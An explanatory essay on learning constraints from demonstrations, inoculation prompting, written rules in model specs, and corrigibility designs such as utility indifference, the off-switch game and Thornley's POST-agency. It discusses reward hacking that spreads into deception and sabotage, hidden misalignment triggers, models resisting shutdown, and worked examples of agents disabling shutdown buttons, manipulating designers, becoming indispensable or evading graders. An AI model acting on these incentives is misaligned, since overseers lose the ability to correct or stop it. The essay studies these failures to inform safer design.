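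Observers can also narrow down the reward by watching experts in several environments. An honest expert in the laboratory that rejects false entries would not submit them forever, which rules out the reward of 25. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which environments to show experts, because experts' time is expensive. Their method first goes through all the environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks the ones that would most reduce its uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of samples needed, and the bound's rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

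### Keeping constraints separate from the reward

Adding an inferred constraint to the reward worked well in the tests by Hugessen and colleagues, but those tests used the same robots and tasks throughout. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the inferred constraint is used in a new environment.

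Their example has two paths, one of which passes through an unsafe state. The expert takes the safe path even though it earns less. An observer can explain this choice with either a penalty added to the known reward (a "reward correction") or a separate constraint that forbids the unsafe state. The table uses one of the values their example allows.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the original environment | 2 | 1 |
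| Reward after the correction | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward in the new environment | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward after the same correction | 1 | 0.5 |

The correction of −1.5 was large enough to explain the expert's choice, but in the new environment it is too small to keep the agent safe. The separate constraint still works because it removes the unsafe path, however high its reward. A correction of −10 would also have worked, but nothing in the expert's behaviour shows that the observer should choose it.

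Yue and colleagues state that a correction becomes unsafe if the new environment raises the value of a forbidden act, compared with the alternatives, by more than the margin that kept the act unattractive. In the freezer example, a penalty of 15 leaves falsifying 5 below stopping. If another laboratory's reward for a closed log is 16 instead of 10, falsifying is 1 above stopping, and the agent will do it whenever the sensor is broken.

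They also prove that a separately inferred constraint keeps the agent away from forbidden acts in the new environment, even if those acts have become more profitable. The guarantee covers only absolute constraints, and only acts that would have earned more than the expert's own behaviour in both environments. If shifting the clock gained nothing in the original laboratory, the expert's refusal to do it reveals no constraint, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the trick becomes profitable elsewhere.

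Four experiments matched the theory. In each, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without entering forbidden squares. Its moves were random 5% of the time in the original grids and 10% of the time in the new ones. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in every original grid, but 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones. In the new grids, the inferred corrections led to unsafe policies, while separate constraints reduced violations to zero and produced rewards close to the expert's. A fixed penalty works worst when the reward rises, so these tests confirm the weakness but don't show how often it would matter in practice.

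Separate constraints need more data. The theoretical upper bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. The extra samples go towards estimating which actions would have given the expert more reward. In the original grids, learning was indeed faster with the corrections.

The guarantee doesn't hold for limits that allow some violations. An inferred cost function then works more like a penalty, although Yue and colleagues argue that it is still less affected by changes in the reward. A safe agent can also perform poorly, since a constraint could forbid everything the expert didn't do. Yue and colleagues guarantee near-optimal performance only if both environments have the same true constraints and similar transition probabilities, and the agent keeps exploring.

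Yue and colleagues assume that the observer knows the ordinary reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) does not make this assumption, and proves that a method for inferring constraints can still guarantee safety, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't.

### The same behaviour under different instructions

The instructions that accompany a training example affect what a language model learns from it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. When the researchers stated in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but it misbehaved much less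 in other settings.

The reward favoured the same behaviour whether or not the instructions allowed it. A rule-following model that cheats learns to break rules if its instructions forbid cheating, but not if they permit it. Similarly, the record-keeper could learn something different from inventing readings to test a display than from inventing them when the instructions ask for honest records.

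Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with fixed training examples in *Inoculation Prompting*. They kept the target replies but changed the prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, then removed this instruction for testing.

| Model | Unwanted behaviour in the examples | Added instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that fails on other inputs | With two of four instructions, the model solved more problems than before training |
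| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambience | Rate those reviews higher | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | Always agreeing with the user | Assume the user is right | Most such instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but toxic replies | Write a mean reply | Four of five instructions reduced harassment |

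The first result is surprising because every training solution was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid code, and that the added instruction kept it from making cheating a habit.

Changing the prompt alone doesn't explain the effect, since unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much worse. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the untrained Qwen model didn't follow the instructions at all.

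The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Telling Gemma to "behave" as if the user's solution was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the method works when a model learns by trial and error.

Some prompts may also still bring out the unwanted behaviour. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without a special instruction, the models very rarely showed the broad misbehaviour that such training can cause. But "You are evil" easily brought it back, and instructions to write insecure or even secure code did so to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave such misbehaviour hidden until something in the context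 triggers it. A record-keeper trained to invent readings only for display tests might therefore invent them again if a real laboratory's instructions mention a display.

### Training on written rules and reasons

A developer can also train a model to consult the rule itself. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a method of this kind, called deliberative alignment.

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning about them before it answers.
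2. A grader that can see the rules selects the best examples.
3. The developer trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall them.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that can see the rules providing the reward.

A record-keeper trained this way could recall "never falsify a record" and work out that shifting the clock would attach a reading to the wrong hour, even if that trick wasn't on a list of penalised acts. To avoid the trick, it must also interpret "falsify" correctly and act on its reasoning. Google's accidental training run showed that what a model writes about a shortcut can change separately from whether the model takes it.

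*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles a developer supplies at the time of use, instead of teaching them one fixed set. To test whether this skill extends to principles the models had not trained on, the researchers compared five models' answers with and without the training.

| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the trained models |
|---|---|
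| Principles supplied in a system prompt | 82.5% to 94.7% |
| Prompt that explicitly asks for reflective reasoning | 66.8% to 86.9% |

The improvement also extended to medical and financial principles, outside the training domains. This is good evidence that models can learn a general skill of applying written principles. The result doesn't show that explaining a principle works better than stating it or giving examples, because the study compared training with prompting.

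To test whether reasons help a model extend a rule, researchers could train three copies of a record-keeper. One would learn from the rule, another from the rule and its purpose, and the third from examples of honest records. All three would need the same amount of training and equal scores on familiar cases. The researchers could then give each copy a chance to shift the clock or fill a gap with an estimate. If the copy that learned the purpose behaved most honestly, that would support the view that reasons help. The researchers would also have to check that this copy didn't use the purpose to excuse false entries it considered harmless.

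### Fixed rules or judgment?

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a mixture of firm limits and judgment. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. When Anthropic replaced it in January 2026, it explained that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to apply broad principles to new situations. In the new constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgment instead of following a rigid checklist.

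Claude also uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. A ranking is close to an outcome-based objective, so Claude does part of the conversion itself. If it misunderstands a principle, the error can enter the data used to train later models.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

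| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Firm limits | A few hard constraints for especially high-stakes behaviour | Safety boundaries that users and developers can't override |
| Other guidance | Priorities and explanations for Claude to weigh | Values, principles and defaults within a chain of command |
| Unforeseen cases | Find the best action by applying broad principles | Work out what people intend, and consult them when necessary |

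The new Spec also combines rules with outcomes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. However, OpenAI does not give its models a general outcome to pursue. In March, it had described benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own.

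In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz views the Spec as still a set of principles and rules for action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue. The passages he quotes warn against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what people "really" want, which replaces their judgment with the model's. The Spec instead asks the model to point out considerations the user may have missed and let the user decide.

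Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers because several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't show a model what to do when the considerations conflict. The freezer log's training data had the same gap, since both rewards agreed on every case. The model would learn more from an example where the rewards differ, such as an accurate reading the agent obtained dishonestly, than from many easy ones.

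The main argument for fixed rules is that people can predict what a model will do and test whether it did. But a test that covers many rules at once can miss violations. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues) studies AI models that judge whether a reply breaks a rule. In one example, a reply encouraged a user to give melatonin to a ten-year-old for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged the reply against a rule about regulated advice alone, but found none when it judged the reply against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains that rule.

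Such inconsistencies nearly always made the judges more lenient, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. Asking the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. A developer who trains with one of these judges could therefore weaken an old rule by adding new ones. Checking each important rule separately would avoid this, but give the judge more work.

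Judgment is harder to test because its purpose is to handle cases that nobody has listed. Good results on familiar cases don't show whether a model will keep records accurate in new ones or has only learned to avoid a few familiar tricks. Models may also behave differently if they classify a situation as a test. Under the new Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. This addresses part of the problem.

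The case for a firm limit is strongest when a violation would be very serious and a model can recognise it reliably. Yue and colleagues' results also favour keeping the limit separate from the reward, so that higher stakes can't outweigh it. Judgment is more useful when the designer can't describe the violations in advance. A firm ban on inventing readings would still hold in a laboratory that pays more for closed logs, but a record-keeper would need to understand what the ban protects to see that shifting the clock is wrong too.

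## Does willingness to be corrected survive conversion?

Several of the record-keeper's rewards contained mistakes that showed up only in new situations. A designer who discovers such a mistake needs to stop the agent and change it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections, even though a rational agent has reasons by default to resist them. If someone replaces the utility function that an agent maximises, the agent will usually do worse by the original function, even if it knows that the new function is the one its designers meant to install.

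Their definition has four parts. A corrigible agent

- tolerates attempts to change it or switch it off, and preferably helps with them
- doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault
- builds new agents and subsystems only if these also accept correction.

The rule "do not interfere with your own shutdown" is narrower, because it doesn't require the agent to repair anything. The time-relative rankings described earlier can match it by placing "I interfere with my shutdown now" below every other outcome. But such a ranking gives the record-keeper no reason to avoid writing a program that will interfere later.

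### Penalties for disabling the button

Suppose the record-keeper's utility is 10 if it keeps working and 4 if the designer shuts it down, and the designer will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Disabling the button guarantees 10, a gain of 3. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that results like this follow from maximising expected utility, not from anything special about shutdown. The record-keeper would have the same reason to prevent a power cut.

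With a penalty of 5, disabling the button is worth 5, which is less than the 7 from leaving it alone. Suppose the stakes grow a hundredfold, so that continuing is worth 1,000 and shutdown 400. Leaving the button alone is then worth 700, while disabling it is worth 1,000 − 5 = 995. In general, if continuing is worth C, shutdown is worth S and the probability of a press is p, a penalty deters the agent only if it is larger than p(C − S). The designer therefore has to know the stakes in advance to set the penalty.

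*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) derives a similar condition for penalties and compares them with a rule called STOP, under which a violation ends the run and earns nothing. Compliance always earns something, so it is always the better choice, however high the stakes. STOP works well in a simulation, where the training program controls the run. In a real laboratory, ending the run requires a way to stop the agent, and a record-keeper that has disabled its button has removed that way.

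Soares and colleagues raise another objection to penalties, which applies however large the penalty is. An agent penalised for deception still gains by changing the designer's beliefs in ways that don't fit the definition of deception, so it has a reason to search for them. They think this search is dangerous even if it is likely to fail. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which they say nobody should do.

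### Making shutdown as good as continuing

The designer could instead change how much shutdown is worth to the agent. The agent prevents the shutdown button from being pressed if shutdown is worth too little, and causes it to be pressed if shutdown is worth too much. If shutdown is worth 16, for example, an immediate press is worth more to the agent than waiting for the designer to decide, which is worth 13 on average. An agent that can't reach the button might then do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

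The designer has some room for error if interference means losing work. Suppose preventing a press loses the record-keeper work worth 1. Prevention is then worth 9, which beats waiting only if shutdown is worth less than 8. Making a press certain beats waiting only if shutdown is worth more than 10, so any value from 8 to 10 is safe. If a more capable agent finds a way to prevent a press that loses only 0.1, the safe range narrows to between 9.8 and 10, and the designer has to set the value of shutdown more precisely.

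Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from a scenario in which someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's idea is to make the AI indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a, the programmers then press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Let U_N be the utility function for normal work and U_S the one for shutting down. If the programmers press the button, the agent receives U_S plus a compensation:

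f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

For the record-keeper, the compensation is 10 − 4 = 6, which raises the value of shutdown to 10. The expected utility is now 10 whatever the probability of a press, so the agent won't give up even 0.01 of utility to change that probability. After a press, the compensation is fixed, so the agent maximises U_S by shutting down.

Unlike a penalty, the compensation adjusts to the stakes. When the stakes grow a hundredfold, the compensation becomes 1,000 − 400 = 600. Someone has to recalculate it throughout the agent's operation, because otherwise an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery would again have a reason to resist it.

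### Why an indifferent agent lets the button break

Suppose the record-keeper writes the software for a robot arm that moves samples in and out of the freezer. It could make the arm halt when the designer presses the button, but this would use working time worth 0.1. Without this feature, the arm would keep running after a shutdown and ruin the samples, which lowers the value of shutdown to −1,000.

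| | Arm halts on shutdown | Arm keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if nobody presses the button | 9.9 | 10 |
| Utility of shutdown before compensation | 4 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 5.9 | 1,010 |
| Utility of shutdown after compensation | 9.9 | 10 |

The record-keeper leaves the arm running. The compensation makes up for all the damage, so the agent doesn't count the damage as a loss. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent prefers the act that is better for its normal work, no matter how small the advantage or how much worse the act makes a shutdown. For the same reason, the record-keeper won't spend a minute repairing a broken button. Until the designer decides whether to press the button, the record-keeper behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody will.

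This behavior also gives the agent a reason to make shutdown coincide with bad news. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a device that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected utility without a press is then 10, and the compensation gives the agent 10 after a press too, so it builds the device. It would also remove any mechanism that presses the button after heads. If its designers tend to shut it down after what it regards as good news, it has a reason to change them.

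Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They are less hopeful about the robot arm, because compensating the agent for bad shutdowns is central to how indifference works. Before anyone presses the button, an agent can't both behave exactly like an ordinary maximiser and give up some of its work to keep the button useful.

### Future states and courses of events

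In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes suspects that an agent cannot be corrigible if its preferences are purely about future states, meaning that they depend only on the state of the world after a plan is complete, usually long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens while the plan is carried out.

Suppose the record-keeper disables its button at nine in the morning and repairs it a minute before midnight. At midnight, the laboratory is in the same state as if the record-keeper had never touched the button, except that more work may be finished, so a ranking of midnight states can't favour leaving the button alone. Byrnes similarly points out that an AI could ensure that people end up in control by taking power from them now and returning it much later. "The humans will remain in control" describes the whole course of events, so no ranking of final states can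 capture it.

Asking the AI to bring about whatever future states its overseer prefers doesn't ensure that it stays willing to be corrected. Such an AI might resist shutdown, kill the overseer, take the overseer's brain apart to learn those preferences in full, and then satisfy them.

Byrnes sketches an alternative for an AI that makes paperclips. The AI gives each plan one score for how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and another for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A plan that maximizes paperclips by overpowering everyone scores 0.3. A plan that produces few paperclips (0.2) and leaves people fully in control scores 0.06 + 0.7 = 0.76. Since neither score can exceed 1, higher stakes can't reverse this result as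 they did with the penalty. But a plan that scores 1 for paperclips and 0.9 for control gets 0.93, so the AI would still give up a little human control for a large gain in paperclips.

This AI has a reason to keep its button working. A plan to rewrite itself or build a successor that resists correction would score badly for human control. Byrnes acknowledges that the AI might still do these things by accident, and that nobody knows how to make sure its idea of human control holds up in strange situations. The AI could give lower scores to plans that lead to such situations, or ask people what to do. It would also make fewer paperclips than an AI that cares only about paperclips. Byrnes considers this unavoidable, since any agent with scruples has fewer options than one without.

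However, considering the course of events is not enough by itself. The utility function that Soares and colleagues studied covered everything that happened in their three-step model, and it still gave the agent bad incentives. A commenter on Byrnes's post also cites Alex Turner's finding that preferences over courses of events would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states.

The same commenter argued that whether an AI can be turned off depends on what would happen if someone tried, even if no one does. This makes it a rule about what is possible, like the modal tasks of Skalse and Abate. Byrnes replied with an ordinary ranking, from best to worst: the person doesn't press the switch; the person presses it and the AI turns off; the person presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter pointed out that an AI with this ranking has a reason to stop the person from pressing.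 The ranking reflects only whether pressing and turning off occur together, whereas the person wants pressing to cause the AI to turn off. Byrnes then proposed scoring every possible history for how corrigibly the AI behaves in it, with manipulation counting against it. This gives the right incentives if someone can write the score, but the score then contains the whole definition of corrigibility.

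### Does training for results wear the preference away?

Critics of this approach argue that a preference for human control might not last. Developers reinforce current AI systems for the results they achieve, and caring about anything else sometimes makes those results harder to achieve. If an AI also has fixed rules, continued training rewards it for finding ways around them. Over time, training would push the AI towards caring only about results.

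One reply is that the AI could want people to stay in control, rather than follow a rule reluctantly while looking for loopholes, as this objection assumes. It would then use its intelligence to keep people in control, as it does with its other goals, and would close any loopholes it found.

The reply is convincing for a finished agent that is deciding whether to change itself. It is weaker for an agent still in training, because training strengthens the habits that get rewarded, whatever the agent wants. Suppose the record-keeper closes 2% more logs when it ignores a request to pause, and the training program doesn't check for pauses. Each time it happens to ignore a request, it gets slightly more reward, so training makes it more likely to ignore the next one. A developer can prevent this by also rewarding obedience to pauses, but only if the program detects disobedience. How fast the preference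 for obeying would weaken depends on how often obedience and results conflict in training.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley, whose criticism of coherence theorems appeared earlier, divides the shutdown problem into three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. His shutdown theorems, which build on those of Soares and colleagues, suggest that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

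One source of the difficulty is that complete preferences require an agent to either prefer one of two runs or value them exactly equally. An agent that prefers the longer run has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers the shorter run has a reason to cause the press. If the agent values them exactly equally, any small improvement to either run creates a preference. This is why utility indifference needs constant recalculation.

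In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories with the same time until shutdown. For example, if shutdown comes at noon, a record-keeping agent might prefer closing ten logs before then to closing nine. It would have no preference between either of these outcomes and any run that lasts until midnight.

No single utility function can represent such preferences. Let A be a run that stops at noon, and let B and B+ be runs that stop at midnight, with more closed logs in B+. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between A and B+, so a utility function would have to give all three the same number. But the agent prefers B+ to B, so B+ would also need a higher number than B.

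Two utility functions together can leave a pair of options unranked, which a single utility function can't do. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno, 2020) describes a consumer, Ann, who judges amounts q₁ and q₂ of two goods by both q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂. Ann considers one bundle at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both. Three units of the first good score 3 and 3, while two units of the second score 2 and 4, so Ann can't rank them. For the record-keeper, one function could be the number of closed logs plus 1,000 for each hour of the run, and the other could be the number of closed logs minus 1,000 for each hour. With fewer than 1,000 logs, the two functions agree on how to rank runs of the same length and disagree on how to rank runs of different lengths.

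Lacking a preference doesn't by itself stop an agent from disabling its button, since the agent has no preference against the result. Thornley proves that his condition, together with others, implies a stronger one called Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is. One simple way to do this is to average the utility of the trajectories of each length, then weight every length equally.

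Suppose the record-keeper could tamper with the button, which would reduce the probability of a shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 but incur a penalty of 1 whether or not the shutdown occurs.

| | Leave the button alone | Tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a long run | 10 | 9 |
| Utility of a short run | 4 | 3 |
| Ordinary expected utility | 7 | 8.4 |
| Equal weight for each length | 7 | 6 |

An ordinary maximiser tampers with the button, but the agent that gives equal weights doesn't. The equal weights also solve the robot arm problem. Leaving the arm running lowers the value of a short run to −1,000, and short runs always count for half, so the agent gives up the 0.1 to make the arm halt. This is an advantage over utility indifference, which in effect ignores shutdown until it happens.

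An agent that ignores the probabilities of different run lengths won't repair the button if the repair lowers its payoff by 0.1 and only makes short runs more likely. This simple averaging also doesn't remove the incentive to build the device in the coin example. If shutdown is worth 4 however the coin lands, watching the coin averages (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5, and building the device averages (10 + 4)/2 = 7. Thornley argues that Neutrality+ keeps agents willing to shut down and still useful, but these averages suggest that a designer would have to add a separate reason for maintaining the button.

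### Putting shutdown first, or leaving the decision to people

Lexicographic utility, the list of scores compared in order, can supply such a reason. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach to corrigibility. For the record-keeper, the first score could be minus the probability that something keeps running after the designer presses the button, and the second could be its usual utility. If a press is certain to stop everything, making the robot arm halt then scores (0, 9.9), which beats any option with a lower first score.

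If the first score measures how often a button press fails, the agent can keep it at zero by making sure nobody ever presses the button. If it measures whether a press would work, the agent can leave the button working and talk the designer out of using it. The honest and persuasive plans then both have a first score of 0, and the persuasive plan wins on the second score, 10 to 7. A lexicographic design therefore needs further safety scores, including one for honesty, ranked ahead of the task score.

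Soares and colleagues also warn against keeping shutdown working "at all costs". An agent with that instruction could use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it would stop if asked. As with other lexicographic scores, even a tiny reduction in the risk that shutdown fails would outweigh any number of closed logs.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) tries to get the same behaviour from an agent's uncertainty about what people want. A robot considering an action can carry it out, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person decides rationally, the robot never has an incentive to disable the switch.

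Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that its action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 7, because the person stops the action whenever it would be harmful. The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving the decision to the person. But if the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which is less than acting at once when e is above 0.3.

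The robot's incentive to wait also shrinks as it becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so a human error rate above 1% makes the robot prefer to act. Its confidence could be mistaken, and that is when people most need to stop it. In an example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it is certain of the goal itself, so it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

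*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines conditions that a successful design should meet. One is shutdown instructability, which requires the agent to obey shutdown requests and to ensure that the person in charge is vigilant. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever it is needed, and may also request it when it isn't.

This condition is close to the original rule, but Carey and Everitt point out that an agent can exploit a loophole in it by making itself indispensable. Suppose the record-keeper gradually takes over the freezer's cooling, so that switching it off would thaw every sample. The designer is still vigilant and the agent would still obey, but a shutdown would now do so much damage that the designer no longer has a reason to ask for one. Nobody has tampered with the button, so an observer who checks only for interference or disobedience finds nothing wrong. They also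 note that their condition leaves room for other kinds of manipulation.

### A rule against resisting correction

Language models have resisted shutdown in some tests. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that addresses this problem in its own models through rules. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft bars models from resisting correction or shutdown and requires them to treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that any system a model delegates work to must operate within limits at least as strict and must also honour shutdown instructions. This requirement covers cases like the robot arm, where utility indifference fails.

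Microsoft invited public comments on the draft for six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. If it trains them with rewards, it will have to convert the code into rewards, and treating a violation as a failure isn't precise enough for that. Suppose finishing a task earns 10, while honest failure and a detected violation both earn 0. A model that can't finish the task within the rules then loses nothing by trying to break them, and gains 10 whenever it finishes and the grader misses the violation.

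The reward matches the code only if a detected violation earns less than honest failure and, as with false log entries, the grader detects enough of the violations. A model that can interfere with its own monitoring can reduce the share the grader detects.
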